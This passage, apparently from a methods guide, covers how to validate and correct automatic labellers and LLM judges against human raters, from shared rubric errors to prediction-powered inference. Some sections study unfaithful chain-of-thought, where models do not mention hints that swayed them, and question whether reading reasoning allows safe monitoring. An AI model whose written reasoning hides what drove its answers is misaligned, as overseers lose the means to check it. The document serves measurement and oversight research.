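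Angdembay and colleagues split the data into right and wrong answers to test whether correctness explained the judge's agreement with the human raters. The judge scored 0.83 on the right answers and 0.68 on the wrong ones. Correctness is constant within each group, so it can't explain the agreement that remains. Researchers can do the same with any cue they can measure, such as length, but they have to suspect the cue first.

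A treatment that changes the cue could create an effect in both the detector's labels and the human raters' labels. Suppose it raised the share of wrong answers by 20 points, while the raters still labelled as unfaithful 45% of the reasoning behind wrong answers and 14% of the reasoning behind right answers. The share of reasoning they labelled unfaithful would rise by about 6 points. This increase would be real if models reason less faithfully when they are wrong, but it would be a shared error if the raters merely judge reasoning more harshly when the answer is wrong.

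### When the claim is about something nobody can read

A detector and a rater who both read the written reasoning can agree that it never mentions a hint, yet both be wrong about whether the hint influenced the process that produced the response. Young acknowledges that all three methods share this limit, since they assess only whether the visible text acknowledges the hint.

The detector and the raters may also share an assumption about which text to read. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. If the detector and the raters read only the final answers, they could agree perfectly on a rate about a third as high as the one in the reasoning.

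Tests that intervene on the reasoning don't depend in the same way on reading it, but their results can be hard to interpret. A common one deletes written steps one at a time and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. A large change suggests that the model was relying on its stated reasoning. In Angdembay and colleagues' data, however, reasoning that annotators called unfaithful usually showed a larger change than reasoning they called faithful, giving an AUROC of 0.35 against the human labels.

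They conclude that the test measures how tightly an answer depends on the written steps, which is different from faithfulness as people judge it. A model that truly solved a problem can often work out the answer again after losing a step, so its answer barely changes. That explanation is plausible, but the annotators could also be wrong, because they can't tell from a well-argued solution whether the model needed it. Neither the test nor the human labels should serve as ground truth without further evidence.

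### Making the evidence more independent

The easiest remedy is to have a second person write the raters' guide, working from the claim in the study's conclusion and without seeing the detector's word list or prompt. If the effect is about the same under the detector's definition and the guide's, it can't be due to the wording of a shared rubric. If the effect differs, someone has to decide which definition fits the claim, and more labels won't settle that. Even so, two people in the same field may make the same assumption without discussing it.

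Young recommends reporting a range across methods, such as 69.7% to 82.6%. A study of an effect needs to report the range of its effect estimates across methods, which can look very different. The difference between sycophancy hints and grader hints, for example, runs from −24 to +17 points. The true effect may also lie outside the range, because all the methods may share an error.

Raters from outside the project are less likely to know which mistakes the detector makes or which result the researchers expect. But they read the same responses with the same guide, so they can't correct an error in either. Researchers could ask a few of them to label a sample using only a plain statement of the claim. These raters will agree with each other less, but their labels may show that the guide counts something an ordinary reader would not.

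If raters must see the detector's labels, Dietz and colleagues suggest reversing some of them to see whether the raters object. This catches raters who approve everything, but not those who sincerely share the detector's assumptions. A reversed label may also be easier to spot than a plausible mistake.

Adding a different kind of evidence usually helps more than adding another reader. In Young's study, for example, each model answered the question with and without the hint, so a switch to the hinted answer is evidence that the hint mattered. A single switch is weak evidence, however. Angdembay and colleagues gave models hints towards the right answer on problems they had failed, and kept the cases where the model switched without mentioning the hint. On a fresh attempt without a hint, the models solved 59% of these problems, so many of the switches may have been luck. Repeating each question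 several times with and without the hint would give a better estimate of the hint's influence.

An exact checker, such as a test that shows whether code works, is better still because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the text. But it can usually cover only part of a claim, as Dhuri's hidden tests did.

Researchers can also plant cases whose status they know. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims to overstate the evidence, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" or removing a "may". Three annotators confirmed the direction of each edit without knowing which sentence was the original. Seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim too strong. They noticed a stronger quantifier 44.5% of the time and a missing hedge 21.0% of the time. A study of a treatment that removes hedges should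 therefore not rely on one of these judges to detect overclaiming.

The annotators saw the two versions side by side, which makes a missing hedge easy to spot. Raters who see only one version might miss it as often as the judges do, and then raters and judges would agree because both had missed it. Planting a few pairs in the rating file, with the two versions of each pair placed far apart, would show whether this happens.

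Planted cases can be mislabelled. Some of the supposedly harmless edits added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a new claim. For 67% of one batch of 46 padded or expanded sentences, a majority of annotators thought the edit had changed the strength of the claim. Automatically filtering out such phrases reduced this to 11%.

Planted cases may also differ from naturally occurring behaviour. Angdembay and colleagues tested this for unfaithful reasoning, which they planted in two ways. In one, they gave a model the correct answer and told it to write a justification. In the other, they used the unmentioned hints described above. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to separate each kind of planted case from genuine reasoning, then tested the classifiers on the human-labelled cases.

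The instructed justifications were detectable in all seven models tested, but classifiers trained on them did no better than chance on the human-labelled cases. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.43 on wrong answers and 0.56 on right ones. Classifiers trained on the hint cases did somewhat better, reaching 0.62 for Llama on wrong answers (p = 0.017). For Qwen 2.5 7B, classifiers trained on hint cases from maths questions scored 0.48, although those trained on cases from a set of logic questions did transfer. A detector that passes a test on instructed cases may therefore fail on natural ones. This comparison also treats the human labels as correct, so the annotators' errors could partly explain a failure to transfer.

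The most direct test of a suspected shared error is a prediction that would fail if the shared assumption were false. In the apology example, researchers could add a condition that makes the model apologise more but gives it no reason to admit failure more often. If the labels are valid, the measured rate should stay at about 10%. If it rises to 20%, both the detector and the raters are counting apologies as admissions of failure. The result is clear only if the new condition doesn't change how often the model admits failure, which researchers may have to assume.

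Henseke and colleagues could not directly observe how far AI could help with a job, so they used predictions of this kind. Workers' reports of using AI might agree with the models' ratings only because both reflect the same public discussion. If so, the ratings should add little to earlier measures drawn from the same literature. They should also be better at predicting answers to a survey question that mentions AI than to one that doesn't. The ratings did add predictive information to the earlier measures.

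Pay and job vacancies, which don't depend on what workers call "AI", were less helpful. The pay gap between more and less exposed jobs began to narrow before ChatGPT appeared, and the average link between exposure and vacancies was indistinguishable from zero after the researchers allowed for remote work. Henseke and colleagues conclude that the ratings are informative, but that the size of any shared error remains unknown.

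### When sharing a definition is legitimate

The detector and the raters should share a definition when the claim is only about that definition. For example, if the claim is that a model's reasoning mentions a hint more often under one prompt than another, it is correct to count mentions that had no influence on the answer. In the apology example, the 20-point effect is correct for the claim that the model more often apologises or admits failure. Human raters are still useful in such a study because a word list can miss mentions in unfamiliar wording.

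The reply fails when the conclusion goes beyond the definition. Young compares three figures for how often the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints: 39% in an earlier study by other researchers, 94.8% by the patterns and panel, and 74.8% by Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts and model versions differed between the studies, but Young argues that the figures also measure different things under the name "faithfulness". Researchers who count mentions can avoid this confusion by calling their result a rate of mentions. If they go on to argue that people can monitor a model safely by reading its reasoning, they need evidence that the reasoning reveals what influenced the answer, and agreement about mentions doesn't provide that.

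## Using the human labels to correct the estimate

Once raters have labelled a random sample of responses from each condition, researchers can use the labels to correct the detector's estimate as well as to test it. The human labels alone give an estimate of the effect that is free of detector error but imprecise, because the sample is small. The detector labels every response, so its estimate is more precise but may be biased. A good correction uses the human labels to remove the bias while keeping some of the detector's precision.

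### Reversing the detector's error rates

The oldest method comes from Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who showed in 1978 how to estimate the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect screening test. The detected rate equals (1 − specificity) + J × the true rate, so solving for the true rate gives

corrected rate = (detected rate − (1 − specificity)) / J

In the hypothetical study, where specificity is 0.95 and J is 0.85, the detected rates of 13.5% and 30.5% become

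- control: (13.5 − 5) / 0.85 = 10%
- treated: (30.5 − 5) / 0.85 = 30%

which are the true rates, and the effect is 20 points again.

The result is exact only because the error rates are known. In real studies, researchers have to estimate them from human labels, and dividing by J magnifies any error. When J is 0.2, a 1-point error in the detected rate becomes a 5-point error in the corrected rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, simulated a judge of this quality and found that Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the best alternatives.

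They also tried the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. The judges had a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and the correction gave 90% intervals for one model's win rate that were 76 to 96 points wide, out of a possible 100. The best methods gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide. Each estimate used only 41 to 49 human labels, but those labels alone would give an interval 23 to 26 points wide by the usual formula. With judges this weak and so few labels, no correction seems to have improved on using the human labels alone.

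Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. Even with unlimited automatic labels, a detector with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 improves precision only if the base rate is between about 17% and 83%, and one with both at 0.85 never does. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the conditions for improving precision, although GPT-4.1 mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

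Each condition also needs to be corrected with its own error rates. In the earlier example of a false effect, the detector's specificity is lower in the treated condition, so it flags 13.5% of control responses and 22.5% of treated responses when both true rates are 10%. Correcting each condition with its own error rates recovers the 10%. A researcher who measured the error rates only on control responses would correct the treated rate to (22.5 − 5) / 0.85, or 20.6%, and the false effect would grow from 9 to 10.6 percentage points.

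The same mistake can cause larger errors with real models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Gemma 3 12B answered biology questions correctly 4.8 points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points behind. With separate error rates, the interval included Gemma's actual lead, but it ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead.

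Correcting two models' results with the same error rates can mislead even when a test finds no significant difference in the judge's errors between them. On maths questions, the two models differed by only 0.3 points, and the judge's J did not differ significantly between them. The judge's raw labels still put Gemma behind by 4.6 points, and the shared correction nearly doubled this gap to 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The test may have missed a real difference in J. The judge can also have the same J on two models but different sensitivity and specificity, because a rise in one can offset a fall in the other.

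### Adding the average gap

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for scientific studies that combine a few real measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning system. For a yes-or-no label, researchers follow three steps in each condition:

1. Have raters label a random sample of the responses.
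2. For each response in the sample, subtract the detector's label from the human label (1 for yes, 0 for no), and average these gaps.
3. Add the average gap to the detector's rate in the remaining responses.

The expected gap is the signed error with its sign reversed. In the false-effect example, it is −3.5 points in the control condition and −12.5 in the treated one. The corrected rates are 13.5 − 3.5 and 22.5 − 12.5, both 10%, so the corrected effect is zero.

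This works whatever causes the detector's mistakes, as long as the sample is random within each condition. But researchers can't pool the gaps across conditions. If they add one average gap to both rates, it cancels when they subtract one rate from the other, and the detector's estimate of the effect doesn't change.

Like the signed error, the gap changes with the base rate even when the detector's error rates stay the same. Rogan-Gladen has an advantage here because a researcher can reuse error rates from an older audit with a different base rate, if there is good reason to think those error rates haven't changed. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, it was the only method compared that stayed unbiased when the audit and the study had different base rates. A fresh random audit of each condition removes that problem, and prediction-powered inference is then more precise than Rogan-Gladen.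 Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that this always holds in large samples unless the detector is perfect.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must not depend on the data used for the correction. Researchers break this rule if they read the audited responses, add the missed phrases to the detector's word list, and then use the same responses to calculate the correction. The revised detector will make fewer mistakes on those responses than on the others, so the correction will be too small. Researchers should improve the detector on one set of responses and audit it on another.

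A software library called GLIDE automates several versions of the method. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested it on R-Judge, a benchmark for recognising safety risks in records of AI agents' actions, where the judge's raw rate was wrong by about 13 points. The corrected 90% intervals kept their stated coverage and were 16% to 20% narrower than intervals from the human labels alone. Getting intervals that narrow without the judge would take roughly 40% to 55% more human labels, so the saving is useful but modest.

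### Why a correction can lose precision

Removing the bias can reduce precision by more than the detector's labels increase it. Suppose raters label 200 responses per condition in the false-effect example, and the detector labels another 1,000 per condition. The standard errors of the estimated effect are as follows.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 4.4 points |
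| Prediction-powered inference | 3.5 points |
| The 200 human labels per condition alone | 3.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with tuned weights | 2.4 points |

The basic correction is less precise than the human labels alone because the detector makes so many mistakes in the treated condition. It mislabels 14.5% of those responses, while only 10% show the behaviour. The gaps therefore vary more (a variance of 0.129) than the human labels do (0.090), which makes an average of 200 gaps less precise than an average of 200 human labels. In the study with a true effect of 20 points, the basic correction with the more reliable detector lowers the standard error from 3.9 points to 3.0.

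*PPI++* (2023) introduced a version that prevents this loss by giving the detector's labels a weight:

corrected rate = human rate in the audit + weight × (detector's rate elsewhere − detector's rate in the audit)

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 gives the human labels alone. The difference in brackets shows whether the audit contains unusually many flagged responses by chance. Suppose that in the treated condition the raters find the behaviour in 11% of the audited responses, and the detector flags 25% of the audited responses but 22.5% of the rest. The audit probably contains slightly too many cases of the behaviour, so the human rate should be lowered, but by less than the full 2.5 points because many flags are wrong. The best weight is about 0.32, which lowers the estimate by 0.8 points to 10.2%.

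Chen, Lu and colleagues derive the best weight for yes-or-no labels:

weight = share of responses not audited × J × p × (1 − p) / (d × (1 − d))

where p is the true rate and d the detected rate. In the control condition the weight is about 0.55. As J approaches zero, so does the weight, and the method falls back on the human labels instead of magnifying their errors. They also show that, in large samples, no other standard method for this design is more precise. Researchers have to estimate the weight from the audit, so with very few labels the tuned version can still be slightly worse than the human labels alone.

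In the example, tuning reduces the standard error to 2.4 points, which would otherwise take about 310 human labels per condition instead of 200. Even an unlimited number of automatic labels would reduce it only to 2.3 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the audit. Researchers should therefore decide before the study how many human labels they need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for this and warns that treating automatic labels as human ones overstates a planned study's power.

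### When some responses are more likely to be audited

The methods so far require a simple random sample from each condition. *Design-based supervised learning*, which Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023 for social scientists who label text with language models, also works with a stratified audit, where flagged and unflagged responses have different chances of being read. It gives every response an adjusted label:

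adjusted label = automatic label + (human label − automatic label) / probability of being audited

Unaudited responses keep their automatic labels. Researchers then analyse the adjusted labels as they would human labels, for example by subtracting one condition's average from the other's.

The stratified audit described earlier for the control condition shows why the probabilities matter. The detector had flagged 135 of 1,000 responses. Raters rejected 33 of the flagged responses they read, each standing for 1.35 responses, and found one case it had missed, standing for 8.65. The corrected count is 135 − 33 × 1.35 + 8.65, or about 99, close to the true 100. If the researcher ignored the probabilities and averaged the gaps for the 200 audited responses, the result would be −16 points, giving a corrected rate of −2.5%.

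Adjusted labels are meaningful only as averages. The missed case has an adjusted label of 8.65, which says nothing about that particular response.

The correction requires the researcher to know each response's probability of being audited, and that probability must be above zero. This rules out auditing only flagged responses or a hand-picked set of difficult ones. If these conditions hold and the human labels are right, the corrected average is unbiased however bad the detector is.

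### Doubly robust estimation

Sometimes nobody has set the probability that each response will receive a human label. Raters may skip long responses, or the only human ratings may come from an earlier project with different users. Researchers then have to estimate that probability for each response.

Suppose a condition has 1,000 responses, half short and half long, and the behaviour occurs in 10% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones, or 20% overall. Raters label half of the short responses but only a fifth of the long ones. They find 25 cases in 250 short responses and 30 cases in 100 long ones, a rate of 15.7%. Researchers can correct this by weighting each labelled response by the number of responses it represents, which is 2 for short ones and 5 for long ones. This gives 50 + 150 = 200 cases, or 20%. They can also get 20% by predicting the label of every response from its length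 and averaging the predictions.

A *doubly robust* estimate uses both the predictions and the weights. It averages the predictions over all responses, then adds the weighted average of the differences between human labels and predictions. The estimate is valid if either the predictions or the weights are right. When the predictions are right on average for each kind of response, the differences average to zero whatever the weights. Otherwise, the differences correct the average prediction as long as the weights are right. Design-based supervised learning is the safest case because the researcher set each response's probability of being chosen for human labelling, and so knows the weights are correct.

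Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply this to human ratings that come from the wrong mix of raters or system outputs. They prompt an LLM judge to answer as people with particular social and demographic characteristics, use its answers to predict human ratings, and reweight the real ratings to better match the population of interest. The method can make old ratings usable, but it offers no protection if both the predictions and the weights are poor. Researchers who can still draw their own random audit sample don't need to take that risk.

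### Crayton's corrected effect

Crayton applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to the comparison between the Confidence and Neutral prompts, taking the detector's error rates for each prompt from the smaller audit of 48 responses per prompt. The corrected rates were 40.3% and 37.2%, so the estimated effect fell from 0.113 to 0.032, with an interval from −0.146 to 0.197.

The effect was 0.070 according to the labels of the main rater, a language model. Crayton describes the corrected figure as close to this, but it is less than half as large, and an interval 34 points wide would be consistent with almost any plausible effect. The correction for Confidence depends on 5 false positives among 28 responses. With 4 false positives, the corrected effect would have been 0.056.

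Crayton is right not to treat the corrected figure as a finding. When a rater has labelled all the responses in a comparison, the effect calculated from those labels needs no correction, and here its interval was less than a third as wide as the corrected figure's. A correction is worthwhile when the detector has labelled many more responses than raters could read.

### A precision check that passed

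*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) uses that kind of data. A small language model had labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not, and Farahat wanted to compare the pay of remote jobs with that of similar on-site jobs. The detector's labels define the groups being compared, as they did in Kireyev's study of what users do after a refusal.

When the model labelled an advertisement as remote, the text supported the label about 95% of the time, so the model would have passed a check of flagged advertisements. But it missed 55% of the jobs that employers marked as remote. Remote jobs paid about 9% more according to the model's labels. The corrected estimate was about 15%, so the original was nearly 40% too low.

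The model usually caught short advertisements that mentioned remote work at the top, and often missed long ones that mentioned it once. Long advertisements tended to be for better-paid jobs, so the missed remote jobs paid about 8% more than the ones it caught in comparable groups. Farahat tested how much this mattered by using the employers' markings as the truth. Removing the model's false positives still left the estimated pay gap far too low, but removing its misses corrected it. When Farahat kept the same number of misses but chose them at random, about two thirds of the bias disappeared.

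For the correction, human raters read 650 advertisements without seeing the salaries. The sample was drawn with known probabilities from both the flagged and the unflagged advertisements. The result is less conclusive than the headline suggests, because the 95% interval for the corrected pay gap runs from about 8% to 21%, which includes the uncorrected 9%. The employers' marking is better evidence that the model's labels were biased, since it covers every advertisement and gives a gap of about 16%.

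The employers' marking has errors too. Of the advertisements that the model seemed to have flagged wrongly, 86% were remote according to their text, and the employer had not ticked the box. About half of the advertisements it missed didn't state where the work took place, so nobody could have labelled them from the text. Farahat calculated the result both with the employer's marking for these advertisements and with all of them treated as not remote, and the two results were almost the same.

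### What correction can't repair

All of these methods move the estimate towards the one the human raters would have given if they had read everything. If the raters are biased, the corrected estimate will be biased in the same way.

In the earlier example of a rater who knows the conditions and favours the treated one, a perfect correction would turn the detector's 3-point understatement into a 3.5-point overstatement. If the raters and the detector both count apologies as admissions of failure, the average gap between their labels is zero in each condition, so the correction does not change the estimate.

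Farahat found signs of rater bias in the audit. A person had read 200 of the advertisements with the salary visible, then read them again without it. The person's remote labels were about three times as strongly associated with high pay when the salary was visible. The evidence is weak, because the interval for the difference only just excludes zero, but replacing those labels with the blind ones lowered the corrected pay gap for remote jobs by about one percentage point. A second reader, a language model, showed no such shift. Before Farahat reconciled their labels, the two readers agreed on only 67% to 73% of the advertisements, mostly because they disagreed about what counts as remote, for example when a job allows some days at home. The corrected pay gap therefore depends on the written rule that settled those cases. A larger audit under the same rule would estimate the gap more precisely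 but would not remove that dependence.
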